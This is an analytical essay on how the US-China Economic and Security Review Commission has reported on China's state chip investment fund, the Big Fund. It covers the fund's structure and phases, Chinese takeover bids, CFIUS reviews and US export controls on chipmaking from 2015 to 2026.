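# How the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has reported on China's Big Fund

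## The Commission, the Big Fund and what each can do

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission, or USCC) is a bipartisan body that advises the US Congress on the security effects of trade and investment with China. It has no power to stop a purchase or a shipment itself and works through Congress. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which the chip trade calls the Big Fund, is an investment company that the Chinese state set up in 2014 to buy stakes in chip companies. The fund does not design or make anything itself and works through the companies whose shares it holds. The Commission has written about the fund since 2015, first as a source of money for buying foreign chip firms and later for chip factories inside China.

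### An adviser to Congress

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 October 2000, the same month that President Clinton signed the law giving China permanent normal trade relations. In the letter that opens the Commission's *2015 Report to Congress* (2015), the chairman and vice chairman quoted its mandate "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what the economic relationship means for US national security. They also listed nine areas that Congress wanted covered, and chips fall under at least two of them: the transfer of production and advanced technology to China, including whether US export control law is adequate, and Chinese investment in the United States.

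Twelve commissioners run the Commission. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three for two-year terms, so each party picks six no matter which holds the majority. Commissioners do not sit in Congress, though some used to. Two who served in 2015, Republican James Talent and Democrat Carte Goodwin, were former senators.

The Commission holds hearings each year and publishes a report in November. In 2015 the commissioners held seven public hearings, heard 62 witnesses and took classified briefings from the executive branch. After the April hearing, on China's five-year plans, the Commission told Congress that it would examine the same issues in greater depth in the annual report. The commissioners adopted that report, with its 37 recommendations, by 11 votes to 1. In its recommendations, the Commission typically asks Congress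 to pass a law or to direct a department to act. Congress does not have to respond, and a recommendation binds the Commerce Department or any other agency only if Congress turns it into law.

On its website the Commission describes its research as an annual report, staff-led reports and contracted work, and it also takes testimony at hearings. These documents express the views of different people, so not all of them can be cited as the opinion of "the USCC". The annual report gives the view of the commissioners who voted for it, while a staff paper gives the view of its authors. The trade bulletin in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) discussed the fund is a staff paper, and it ends with a disclaimer that publication does not necessarily mean that the Commission, or any one commissioner, endorses the conclusions. A contracted study gives the views of the outside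 researchers whom the Commission paid, such as Leigh Ann Ragland and colleagues, who wrote *Red Cloud Rising* (2013), on Chinese cloud computing. Testimony gives only the witness's view. Oliver Melton, a State Department analyst, was speaking in his personal capacity when he told the April 2015 hearing that state-directed industrial policy worsens corruption and misallocates resources.

In practice the categories overlap, because the staff draw on contracted studies and the commissioners quote witnesses. The adopted report, for example, repeats Melton's warning and attributes it to him. The conclusions and recommendations the commissioners voted on are the safest guide to their own views.

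### How the Big Fund works

The fund grew out of guidelines for the chip industry that the Chinese government issued in June 2014. According to the staff's summary in the August bulletin, the guidelines set targets of 350 billion yuan in annual sales by 2015, growth of more than 20 percent a year until 2020, and a leading place in the global supply chain by 2030. The government wanted the revenue that foreign chip firms were earning in China and regarded dependence on Western technology as a security risk. Domestic companies supplied only 8.2 percent of the chips China consumed in 2013, and the country's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was about two generations behind its foreign rivals in process technology.

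The government has raised the money in three rounds, each a separate company with its own shareholders.

| Phase | Founded | Capital (billion yuan) | Principal shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 | Ministry of Finance, China Development Bank's investment arm, China National Tobacco |
| II | October 2019 | 204.2 | Ministry of Finance, China Development Bank's investment arm, provincial and city investment companies |
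| III | May 2024 | 344.0 | Ministry of Finance, China Development Bank's investment arm, a Shanghai city investment company, six large state banks |

The Phase I figure combines 98.7 billion yuan of registered capital, the sum that ordinary shareholders subscribed, with 40 billion yuan of preferred shares. The registered capital matches the amount that the Commission's staff reported as raised by December 2014. For the later phases, the table gives registered capital, which shareholders may pay in over several years, so it measures a commitment and is a poor guide to how much the fund has spent by any given date.

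A management company, Sino IC Capital, chooses the Big Fund's investments. The fund then buys new shares in a chip company or puts capital into a subsidiary that will build a particular factory, usually alongside a fund from the city or province that wants the factory. For example, under a 2018 agreement, SMIC kept control of the company that owns its advanced plant in Shanghai with 50.1 percent of the equity, while the Big Fund held 27.04 percent and a Shanghai municipal chip fund held 22.86 percent.

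State banks buy shares in the Big Fund and lend to the companies it invests in. In Phase III, six of them subscribed about a third of the fund's capital. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's State-Led Market Reform and Competitiveness Agenda*, a section of the 2015 report, explains that Chinese state banks generally prefer borrowers whose debts they expect the government to cover. A stake held by the Ministry of Finance's own fund is a fair sign that the government will. The fund's investments include SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips to other firms' designs; the memory makers Yangtze Memory and ChangXin Memory; JCET, which packages and tests finished chips; and the equipment makers Naura and AMEC.

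The Big Fund buys stakes in companies rather than giving them grants, for which they would owe nothing in return. As a part-owner, it has a claim on profits and can sell its shares, as it began to do with some Phase I holdings at the end of 2019. State equity can still work as a subsidy if the fund accepts a price or a wait for returns that a private investor would refuse. Showing this requires examining the terms of each deal, not just the size of the fund.

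The fund's companies are harder to distinguish from state-owned enterprises (SOEs), which a government owns or controls. The state created the fund itself. It invests in firms ranging from SOEs to private companies with a minority state holding, and a Big Fund stake does not by itself turn a private company into an SOE. The distinction may not matter much in China. Marshall Meyer, a management scholar whom the Commission quoted in the same section, argued that in companies with mixed ownership "the decision lies with the state", however many shares are in private hands. If Meyer is right, the percentage of a company that the fund holds is a poor measure of the fund's influence.

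The figure of $150 billion covers all planned support for the industry, though writers sometimes give it as the size of the Big Fund alone. It appears to be the same estimate that the Commission's staff reported in 2015 as up to one trillion yuan, or $161 billion, over ten years. Of that, 120 billion yuan was to come from the national fund, and the staff expected another 600 billion from local governments and private equity funds by 2020. That leaves 280 billion yuan without a named source, although the time spans differ. Even the Big Fund's three phases together come to about 687 billion yuan, spread over more than a decade.

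### CFIUS and export controls

The US government has one main instrument for controlling foreign purchases of US businesses and another for controlling exports of goods and technology. The first is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, which reviews purchases for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or send it to the president, who alone can prohibit it. In 2015 CFIUS could review transactions that would give a foreign buyer control of a US business, and it looked more closely when a foreign government controlled the buyer. That test is hard to apply to a fund that takes minority stakes and can finance someone else's bid. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission therefore came to focus on state-directed acquisitions, which are purchases that a government finances or steers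 to serve its industrial policy, whoever the formal buyer is. According to the Commission's *Year in Review* (2015), Presidents Obama and Xi promised in September 2015 to confine reviews of foreign purchases to national security and to keep broader economic concerns out of them. An objection to Chinese industrial policy as such would therefore have been a weak ground for blocking a deal, though the Commission thought the promise too vague to have much practical significance.

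The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports by listing goods, software and technology that companies may not send to certain countries, or for certain uses, without a licence. It also keeps the Entity List of organisations that companies need a licence to supply, and it often refuses that licence. For chips, the strength of these controls depends on how much of what China needs comes from American companies. According to the staff's figures from 2014, US firms held 44 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment and Japanese firms another 32 percent, so Washington had considerable leverage but would have trouble using it alone. US firms also supplied nearly 60 percent of the chips sold in China, a market worth $91.6 billion, and stood to lose revenue from any broad restriction.

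Neither CFIUS reviews nor BIS export controls let the US government intervene when the Big Fund buys shares in a Chinese company. CFIUS can act only if the money is later used in a bid for a US business, and BIS only if the company needs something that US export rules cover.

### The Commission's writing on chips in 2015

Congress had begun to worry about chips by then. Members formed a Semiconductor Caucus in July 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2016). On 5 August the Commission's staff published a monthly trade bulletin whose last five pages, not counting the notes, covered the Chinese chip industry.

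On the twelfth page, they named the fund as the "National Industry Investment Fund" and gave its planned size, the sum raised by then and its purpose, which was to build up national champions and help them consolidate. They also noted that Beijing and Shanghai had set up local funds worth a combined 40 billion yuan. The trade publication Digitimes called the same fund the Big Fund and expected it to pay for advanced production capacity and help Chinese companies buy foreign ones.

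The Commission's staff had less evidence linking the fund to foreign purchases. They cited Taiwan's economics ministry, which had observed that Chinese chipmakers were using "these national funds" to acquire foreign technology. The ministry is well informed, but it speaks for the government of a direct competitor. The staff's own count of mergers could not show whether the fund was paying for foreign purchases, because all 127 deals by Chinese companies that it covered, 24 of which involved foreign assets, took place between 2005 and 2013, before the fund existed. The staff had more support for their argument that policy had changed direction. They argued that a lack of core technology, investment and talent had kept top-down planning from producing a strong chip industry, so the government had turned to buying technology abroad. Their account of why planning failed relied on *Red Cloud Rising*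 and the Chinese industry ministry's explanation of the 2014 guidelines. The Chinese ministry had reason to describe past weaknesses frankly, since they justified the new money.

The bulletin's other concern was technology transfer without the purchase of a US company. In June 2015 a Qualcomm affiliate joined SMIC, Huawei and the Belgian research institute IMEC in a venture to develop 14-nanometre chips, a large step up for SMIC. The staff saw this and similar deals as a condition of access to the world's largest chip market. They did not connect the venture to the fund.

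In the annual report that followed in November, the section on state-led reform discusses chips mainly on page 162, as part of a general account of industrial policy. The Commission listed integrated circuits among the industries that Chinese planners wanted to upgrade, and cited a letter in which 19 US trade associations complained to President Obama of a Chinese programme "to acquire or indigenize U.S. semiconductor technology". Three pages later it reported testimony by Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford economist, that state support in solar power and semiconductors had created a strong capacity to produce but much less capacity to innovate. The discussion does not name the fund. The adopted report repeats two figures from the August staff bulletin, that US firms made up 11 of the top 20 chip suppliers and held roughly 51 percent of the world market, and a footnote cites the bulletin for an overview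 of the industry. The bulletin does mention the fund, but the commissioners had not voted on that paper.

The *Year in Review* section has one more passage on chips, on page 54, where the Commission wrote that Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-owned company, reportedly wanted to buy the US memory maker Micron. The Commission did not mention the fund there either. It also wrongly called Micron the last US-based chipmaker, though three months earlier its own staff had ranked Intel as the world's largest chip supplier.

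## Warnings about state-directed acquisitions, 2015 to 2018

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission first tied the Big Fund to foreign takeovers in its next annual report, released on 16 November 2016. *13th Five-Year Plan* (2016), a section of that report, called the fund "instrumental" in financing both new chip capacity in China and acquisitions abroad. An accompanying table listed 21 Chinese attempts since the start of 2015 to buy all or part of a US chip company, with the fund named as a buyer in only one.

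Proving that a purchase was state-directed, meaning that a government financed or steered it, requires evidence of either government funding or government instructions, and outsiders rarely see the instructions. The Commission therefore argued mostly from the conditions under which Chinese companies buy: the state wants chips, it has made public money available to buyers, buyers have reason to please it, and CFIUS reviews each purchase separately.

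### From industrial plan to purchase

The strongest evidence is for the claim that the state targeted chips, because Chinese planners published their choice. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, usually selects an industry and issues a national plan with targets. Ministries and local governments then write more detailed plans and hand out subsidies, loans and market protection. For chips, this process began with the June 2014 guidelines. *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), by the law firm King & Spalding, says the guidelines aimed for Chinese production to supply half of the country's chip consumption by 2020. A company can help meet that target by building a factory in China, so the plan alone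 does not show that Beijing wanted to acquire any particular foreign firm.

The Commission reported in 2016 that China had 780 government-connected investment funds at the end of 2015, with nearly $326 billion under management, and that officials had created 297 of them that year. In the 2017 chapter, it counted $250.7 billion in central government funding announced since 2014 for strategic industries and for acquiring foreign technology. The largest item was the "National Integrated Circuit Fund", at $107.5 billion or 720 billion yuan.

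The 2017 table's entry for the Big Fund is wrong. It gives the fund six times its planned size because it includes the local and private money expected alongside the national fund. The Commission had listed that money separately in a footnote a year earlier. King & Spalding's figure of just over $20 billion is much more accurate.

The fund also spent most of its money at home. *China's National IC Fund Will Begin to Shift Its Development Focus* (2016), by the market research firm TrendForce, puts the fund's commitments to the domestic industry at nearly 70 billion yuan by December 2016, with about 60 percent of that going to chip factories. "Instrumental" is still defensible for some foreign deals. In 2015, for example, the fund helped the Chinese packaging company JCET buy its larger Singaporean rival, STATS ChipPAC. But a reader of the 2016 report could easily think the fund's main purpose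 was takeovers, when they were only a secondary activity.

The claim that buyers act for the state as well as for profit rests on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's chapter *State-Owned Enterprises, Overcapacity, and China's Market Economy Status* (2016), which argued that many Chinese companies operate in "gray zones" between public and private ownership. The state can influence a private company through a cheap loan from a state bank, a board appointment, or a stake that another company holds on the state's behalf. Political ties also matter. Law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng found that current or former members of state political bodies had founded or controlled 95 of the 100 largest private firms. Subsidies can also exceed a private company's profit, as in 2013, when the carmaker BYD received $108 million from central and local governments, nearly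 130 percent of its net profit.

The Commission acknowledged that the acquisitions could also have ordinary commercial motives. It wrote that technology firms go abroad to acquire technology, and that manufacturers want to be near their customers and to get around protectionism. An American or German buyer would give the same reasons. But the Commission argued that purchases in line with industrial policy also earn support from state banks and capital markets, which gives firms a commercial reason to follow policy. This theory is plausible but very hard to refute, because almost any purchase in a favoured industry will fit it.

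A better test is whether Chinese bidders offered more than private rivals would pay, and the Commission's table gives mixed results. China Resources and Hua Capital offered $2.6 billion for Fairchild Semiconductor, which went to an American buyer for $2.4 billion. But a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation offered $400 million for Pericom and lost to an American company that paid $413 million. China Electronics also lost Atmel to a higher bid from Microchip, which the Commission misidentified as Micron. The higher Chinese offer for Fairchild may only have been compensation to the seller for the extra risk that CFIUS would block the deal.

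The Commission argued that a series of purchases can matter more than any one of them. It counted more than 30 chip deals that Chinese companies had proposed or completed worldwide since 2014, worth nearly $20 billion. That total must exclude the $23 billion bid for Micron. Most of the US targets were small, and because CFIUS examines one transaction at a time, it has little occasion to consider the combined effect of acquiring a dozen small chip designers.

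Yet the same table shows that CFIUS had considerable effect. Of the 21 attempts, 13 had gone through, two were pending and six had failed. In four of the failures (Fairchild, Micron, Western Digital and Global Communications Semiconductors), either CFIUS objected or one of the parties feared that it would. The completed deals with a known price totaled about $3.8 billion, half of it for the image-sensor designer OmniVision. CFIUS was evidently deterring some of the largest bids, so the Commission's complaint is strongest for small companies and minority stakes.

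On 16 March 2017 the Commission extended the argument beyond chips with a hearing on computing, robotics and biotechnology, published as *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017). Kenneth Oye of MIT and Ben Shobert, a healthcare consultant, testified that Chinese firms were buying biotechnology companies to get their technology and patents and to reach foreign markets. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist, urged the United States to make sure "that we control our innovation system".

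In the chapter that drew on the hearing, the Commission wrote that state funds and policies were directly and indirectly supporting a surge in purchases of foreign robotics firms. As examples, it cited Wanfeng's purchase of Paslin in Michigan, Midea's purchase of the German robot maker Kuka, and Shanghai Electric's purchase of the German firm Broetje Automation. Of the three buyers, it described only Shanghai Electric as state-owned. It also counted at least 51 US artificial intelligence companies that had received Chinese investment between 2010 and 2016. Many such investments are for a small share of a start-up, so a law about takeovers would not cover them.

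### Who supplied the money

Five contested bids show how much "state-directed" can cover.

| Target | Bidder | Offer | State money behind the bidder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron (2015) | Tsinghua Unigroup | $23 billion | State university's holding company; a separate Big Fund commitment to Unigroup | Micron refused |
| ISSI (2015) | Uphill Investment | $640 million at first | A Beijing local government investor; any Big Fund share unsettled | Completed |
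| Aixtron (2016) | Grand Chip | €670 million | Finance from a Big Fund leasing company | President Obama blocked the US part |
| Lattice (2017) | Canyon Bridge | $1.3 billion | A central state holding company | President Trump blocked it |
| Xcerra (2018) | Hubei Xinyan | $580 million | Big Fund, through a firm linked to its manager | Parties withdrew |

Of the takeover targets, Aixtron has the clearest connection to the fund. The German company makes machines that lay down thin films of semiconductor material, and it had a subsidiary in California. In 2016 it agreed to a takeover by Grand Chip Investment GmbH, a German shell company. A Luxembourg company owned the shell, and a Chinese partnership, Fujian Grand Chip Investment Fund, owned the Luxembourg company. A businessman, Liu Zhendong, held 51 percent of the partnership, so on paper the buyer was a private investor.

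When President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's US business on 2 December 2016, the Treasury said that money for the deal came from Sino IC Leasing, which belonged to the Big Fund. The fund could therefore back the bid without holding a share in the bidder, Grand Chip. The Treasury also cited the military uses of Aixtron's technology. Obama's order covered only the US business, but Grand Chip let its whole offer lapse. The order came two weeks after the Commission's 2016 report, whose table covered only US companies and left Aixtron out.

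The fund had closer ties to the buyer in the case of Xcerra, a Massachusetts maker of chip-testing equipment. In April 2017, Xcerra agreed to sell itself to Unic Capital, reportedly an affiliate of Sino IC Capital, the Big Fund's manager. A partnership called Hubei Xinyan later replaced Unic as the purchaser, and the two sides abandoned the deal in February 2018 when CFIUS would not clear it. The Commission's 2016 table lists a different Xcerra deal, the December 2015 sale of the company's circuit-board business to a subsidiary of Shenzhen Fastprint for $2.3 million.

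The Micron bid is weaker evidence about the fund, despite its size. Tsinghua Holdings, Tsinghua University's investment company, owned 51 percent of Tsinghua Unigroup, and a private firm run by Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned the other 49 percent. In February 2015 the Big Fund had agreed to invest up to 10 billion yuan, about $1.6 billion, in Unigroup's chip business. That would have covered a small fraction of Micron's price, and there is no evidence that either side meant it for Micron. The bid never got far enough for Unigroup to have to prove its financing. The Commission discussed the bid in its 2015 and 2016 reports, and in the second it corrected its description of Micron, calling it the only US-based maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

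The Commission's table also lists ISSI, a Californian designer of memory chips for cars. Its buyer, Uphill Investment, was a consortium of Hua Capital, SummitView Capital and E-Town Memtek. E-Town is the investment arm of a Beijing development zone, so the deal has a clear link to local government. Hua Capital and SummitView managed other investors' money, and it remains unsettled whether any of it came from the Big Fund. ISSI's owners gained from a rival bid by Cypress Semiconductor, an American company, which pushed Uphill's offer from $19.25 to $23 a share. The $640 million that the Commission recorded appears to be Uphill's opening offer.

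The bid for Lattice, which designs programmable chips, drew on a different source of state money. The bidder, Canyon Bridge, was a new private equity firm with an office in California, and its capital traced back to China Reform Holdings, a holding company under the central government. In 2016 the Commission had mentioned China Reform Holdings as a backer of a new 200 billion yuan state venture fund and said it was unclear whether that fund would buy foreign technology. The Commission's entry for Lattice concerned a smaller investor, Tsinghua Unigroup, which had bought 8.65 percent of the shares for $41.5 million. President Trump blocked the Canyon Bridge purchase on 13 September 2017. The next morning Mike Crapo, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called the rejection a good example of what CFIUS is for.

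The Commission named the Big Fund in only one row of its table, for a deal less well known than any of these. In September 2016, the fund and Beijing Shanhai Capital agreed to buy Analogix, a US designer of chips for phone and virtual-reality displays, for $500 million. The deal is easy to classify because the fund was openly a buyer, though display chips are a less obvious security concern than Aixtron's machines.

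### The proposed ban of 2016

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* (2016) contains 20 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress change the CFIUS statute to bar Chinese state-owned enterprises from buying US companies or gaining "effective control" of them by other means. The ban would have applied in every industry, without requiring a finding that the particular deal posed a security risk. It would still have allowed minority stakes that fell short of effective control. At the time, CFIUS had to follow its 30-day review of a purchase by a foreign government with a 45-day investigation, but it could still approve the purchase.

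Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. panel urges ban on China state firms buying U.S. companies* reported that the Commission proposed the ban because the Communist Party used state-backed enterprises as its "primary economic tool" for national security goals. Dennis Shea, the Republican-appointed chairman, said in Fox Business' *Congress urged to bar US acquisitions by China state firms* (2016) that these companies "are arms of the Chinese state and Communist Party". Carolyn Bartholomew, the Democratic-appointed vice chairman, stressed reciprocity, since China closed large parts of its own economy to foreign investors.

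China's foreign ministry dismissed the report as prejudiced and asked for a level playing field for Chinese investors. In June 2016, Chinese officials had told the commissioners that the government makes no direct payments to private firms. Even if true, that would not rule out a loan from a state leasing company to a private bidder or a share purchase by the Big Fund, since neither is a direct payment.

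The complaint about unequal treatment is a stronger argument against a ban than against case-by-case review. The Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks Chinese investment, found in February 2016 that most Chinese bids still passed CFIUS without trouble. A ban would have stopped harmless purchases by state companies along with dangerous ones. It would also have left American owners who wanted to sell with fewer bidders. Fairchild's board had already rejected a Chinese offer worth $200 million more than its shareholders eventually received, because it feared CFIUS would block the deal. State-owned companies accounted for only about a quarter of Chinese investment in the United States, so a ban would not have covered most of it.

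On its plain wording, the ban probably would not have covered a privately run buyer backed by the Big Fund. The fund itself could reasonably count as a state-owned enterprise because its main owners included the finance ministry and a state bank, so the ban might have applied to the Analogix purchase if the fund's share of the consortium gave it effective control. But Grand Chip's majority investor was a private individual, and the fund's affiliate supplied finance. To apply the ban there, CFIUS would have had to show that the lender controlled the borrower and, through it, the target. The Commission listed preferential lending among the state's means of controlling private companies, but it left that reasoning out of the recommendation.

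The Commission could have used broader wording. Its third recommendation that year, on trade cases, referred to "state-owned and state-controlled enterprises". The chapter supporting the ban also warned that private Chinese companies could pose significant risks and that the degree of state ownership did not necessarily reflect a firm's strategic importance. Both warnings are good arguments against a rule that depends on formal ownership.

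### The wider proposals of 2017

The Commission closed much of this gap a year later. Alliance for American Manufacturing's *China Commission Recommends Action to Address Security Concerns from Chinese Investments* (2017), from a group that represents manufacturers and the steelworkers' union, reports that the Commission made 26 recommendations in its 2017 report and singled out ten as particularly significant. The Commission asked Congress to consider legislation that would bar state-owned or state-controlled Chinese entities, including sovereign wealth funds, from acquiring US assets and require a review whenever any other Chinese buyer sought a controlling interest. It also asked Congress to consider broadening the definition of control to include joint ventures, venture capital funds and licensing agreements.

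The request was worded more mildly, with "consider legislation" in place of "amend the statute", but it would have applied much more broadly. It would have been hard to argue that Canyon Bridge was not state-controlled, given where its capital came from. Grand Chip could still have argued that it was private, but it would have had to submit its bid for the US business for review. Under the broader definition of control, CFIUS could also have examined some of the start-up investments in artificial intelligence that the Commission had counted.

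The economic harm would also have grown, because start-ups depend on outside capital and an investor who faces months of review may go elsewhere. In its computing chapter, the Commission acknowledged that Chinese firms' involvement in American artificial intelligence was creating jobs, funding start-ups and contributing to research. There it asked for a milder measure, that the FBI and the Commerce Department warn universities, start-ups and venture capitalists about the risks of Chinese partners. A warning leaves the decision with the seller, who receives the sale price but bears little of the harm to security.

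In a June report on Chinese economic policy, the White House (2018) used a similar concept. It listed "State-backed, technology-seeking Chinese investment" alongside theft and the recruitment of foreign experts as ways China obtained technology.

Newly announced Chinese acquisitions in the United States had already fallen by more than 90 percent in 2017, to $8.7 billion, according to Rhodium Group's *Chinese FDI in the US in 2017* (2018). Rhodium attributed the drop mainly to Beijing's restrictions on money leaving the country and secondarily to American resistance. The Chinese government's ability to cut off purchases so quickly supports the Commission's view that it had strong control over both public and private buyers. It is weaker evidence that Beijing had chosen the earlier targets, because a government can stop companies from spending abroad without having told them what to buy.

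## Phases II and III and the case for wider export controls

By October 2019, when the Chinese state set up Phase II of the Big Fund, regulators in Washington and Beijing had closed off most takeovers of US chip companies. The fund's money was going to factories and suppliers inside China, where CFIUS has no authority, so export controls were the remaining US tool. Over the next seven years, the Commission wrote less about who was buying American chip firms and more about what China could make for itself.

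### From foreign technology to domestic capacity

The change was gradual. In May 2019, a staff paper by Sean O'Connor still dealt with how Chinese companies obtain technology from the United States. The Commission held a hearing on supply chains in June 2022. BIS imposed its first China-wide controls on advanced chips that October, and in April 2023 the Commission held a hearing on Chinese defence technology and its implications for export controls and investment screening. Roll Call's *China commission calls for stronger tech export controls* (2023) reports that the commissioners found in their annual report that November that the controls had "expanded substantially" but now faced serious obstacles to enforcement, because technology moves freely between China's commercial companies and its military. This problem concerns the Chinese companies that buy the technology, and it would exist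 whether or not the Big Fund owned shares in them.

In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* of its 2024 report, the Commission argued that the country leading in key technologies would shift the balance of power and benefit economically for decades. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the Commission also wanted a task force from several departments to assess how well existing controls worked, so it evidently did not consider that question settled.

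Two hearings in 2025 dealt directly with domestic production. The February hearing was about who was winning under Made in China 2025, the ten-year plan to make China a leading manufacturer in ten sectors. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton, testified that China often tries several strategies at once and then expands the ones that show results. The June hearing covered supply-chain chokepoints. Stewart (2025), the head of the research group Silverado, testified there that the American military depends on ordinary commercial chips. She cited the Congressional Research Service on the Pentagon's heavy reliance on commercial suppliers and a Hoover Institution study on the use of legacy chips in advanced weapons. Both points support concern about legacy chips, but neither measures how many Chinese chips are in American weapons.

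Chan and Stewart spoke for themselves, but the commissioners gave their own view in the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which all 12 approved. Its chapter on industrial policy, *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), credits Chinese planners with across-the-board success in electric vehicles and several other industries. It lists advanced semiconductors among the most notable failures to meet the plan's targets, despite extensive state support.

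The same chapter also covers government guidance funds, which are state funds that steer money to favoured industries. It gives their number as 2,126 and their combined target as $1.8 trillion, but does not name the Big Fund. According to the Commission, guidance funds put money into private investment funds and do not buy stakes in companies directly. The Big Fund's first two phases do not fit this description, because the fund had bought most of its stakes itself. Phase III is closer, because at the end of 2024 it committed about 164 billion yuan to two subsidiary funds.

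In 2026 the Commission's focus shifted again, to artificial intelligence. In March, the staff paper *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argued that free and cheap Chinese AI models attract users, whose use helps improve the models. Chapter 8 of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the "AI stack", from the silicon wafer to the finished model. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, quotes the finding that the gap in computing power is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". The Commission also found that China trails in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and the software that runs Nvidia's processors. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the whole report, describes a turn from manufacturing, energy and space towards data and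 AI. Neither Stan nor Radio Free Asia mentions the Big Fund.

### The argument for wider controls

These documents contain most of an argument for extending export controls, though the Commission did not build it around the fund. The argument begins with what the state pays for. In January 2023, Phase II agreed to invest about $1.17 billion in a Hua Hong plant in Wuxi that would make legacy chips. Within weeks it also invested 12.9 billion yuan in the memory maker Yangtze Memory, which BIS had placed on the Entity List in December 2022. In September 2025, Phase III made one of its first known investments, in a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech that makes wafer-bonding equipment.

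The next premise is that export controls weaken as China develops its own suppliers. Refusing a licence for an etching machine hurts a Chinese chipmaker badly if only American and Japanese companies make one that works. Once a Chinese company sells an adequate substitute, the refusal mostly hurts the American seller. The USCC wrote in 2025 that ending dependence on foreign technology had become Beijing's top technology priority. It quoted Liza Tobin, a risk consultant, who described machines and materials as the "base layer" that determines who can manufacture.

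These premises imply that controlling finished chips is not enough. The United States would also have to restrict chipmaking tools, the parts that Chinese toolmakers import, and sales to the companies that the fund is building up. The case for restricting parts is the strongest, because a Chinese toolmaker that cannot get foreign valves, lenses or pumps cannot easily replace a foreign supplier.

The case for targeting companies because the fund has invested in them is much weaker. The fund holds minority stakes in dozens of companies, including some that make ordinary chips for appliances and phones, and a stake is little evidence of whether a company supplies the military. A chipmaker could also buy out the fund's stake and keep using the same machines. The argument also omits a drawback of wider controls, which is that Chinese toolmakers gain a customer each time BIS bars a foreign tool.

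### What the BIS rules restricted

BIS issued three main packages of chip rules between 2022 and 2024, each wider than the last.

| Rule | Chips | Tools and companies | The Big Fund at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI processors and chips for supercomputers | Equipment and American staff for Chinese plants making advanced logic or memory chips | Phase II investing |
| October 2023 | Processors that Nvidia had slowed down to stay within the first limits | More kinds of tools, including some immersion lithography machines | Phase III in preparation |
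| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need | 24 more kinds of tools, some foreign-made tools, 140 additions to the Entity List | Phase III six months old |

In 2022 BIS restricted supplies to plants that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with 128 or more layers. The rules covered SMIC's and Yangtze Memory's most advanced plants but not the Hua Hong project in Wuxi, which could still buy most American equipment. A large part of the capacity that Phase II funded was therefore outside the rules.

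In its 2023 rules, BIS stopped testing how fast chips exchange data, because Nvidia had met the first limits by reducing that speed. BIS instead used total computing performance and performance per unit of chip area. It also required licences for sales to many more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to order through subsidiaries abroad.

The December 2024 package affected the fund's companies most directly. BIS listed Naura and Piotech, two toolmakers in which the fund had invested, but left out AMEC and ChangXin Memory, which the fund had also backed, so the fund's shareholdings were evidently not its criterion. BIS also did not list the fund or its manager, Sino IC Capital.

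Listing a company does not always stop exports to it. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of chip equipment sales by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that BIS had listed SMIC in 2020 under a permissive policy and then granted licences for equipment.

### Which came first, the controls or Phase III

BIS did not cite the Big Fund as a reason for the three packages. In 2022 it cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. In December 2024 it added the broader aim of impairing the growth of a Chinese chip industry that it said Beijing was building at the expense of American and allied security. BIS was therefore objecting to the policy that the fund serves.

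BIS also listed two investment firms that month, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, for helping the Chinese government acquire foreign companies with sensitive chipmaking technology. The reason resembled the Commission's earlier complaint about state-directed acquisitions, but BIS was using export controls and targeting different investors.

American officials have discussed the fund more openly in trade cases. The US Trade Representative described it at length in a March 2018 report on Chinese technology policy. According to Legis1, which summarises work by the Congressional Research Service, the office determined in December 2025 that China's chip policies justified a response under Section 301, the law on unfair foreign trade practices. The usual response under that law is a tariff, which protects American producers but does not stop Chinese factories from buying chipmaking tools.

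There is better evidence that export controls influenced the fund. Reuters reported in September 2023 that Beijing had approved a third round of the fund in recent months and that chipmaking equipment would be a main focus. That was less than a year after the first BIS package, from which Chinese chipmakers had learned which machines they might lose. The USCC attributes Beijing's emphasis on self-reliance to tension with the United States and expanded export controls.

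But the state had founded a new phase about every five years, and Phase II was nearing the end of its main investment period, so some successor was likely even without the controls. The controls probably affected Phase III's size and its focus on tools more than the decision to create it.

A footnote in the 2025 chapter also puts the start of the drive much earlier. It credits the political scientist Mark Dallas with identifying four turning points: Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance (which it dates to 2014), the controls on the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018, those on Huawei in 2019, and the chip controls of October 2022. The footnote cites testimony from June 2022, so the fourth turning point must come from another source. Snowden's disclosures are the most useful example here because they had nothing to do with export controls and coincided with the fund's creation.

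### How large Phase III is

Phase III's capital was worth about $47.5 billion at its founding. Over the fund's registered life of 15 years, that averages about $3.2 billion a year.

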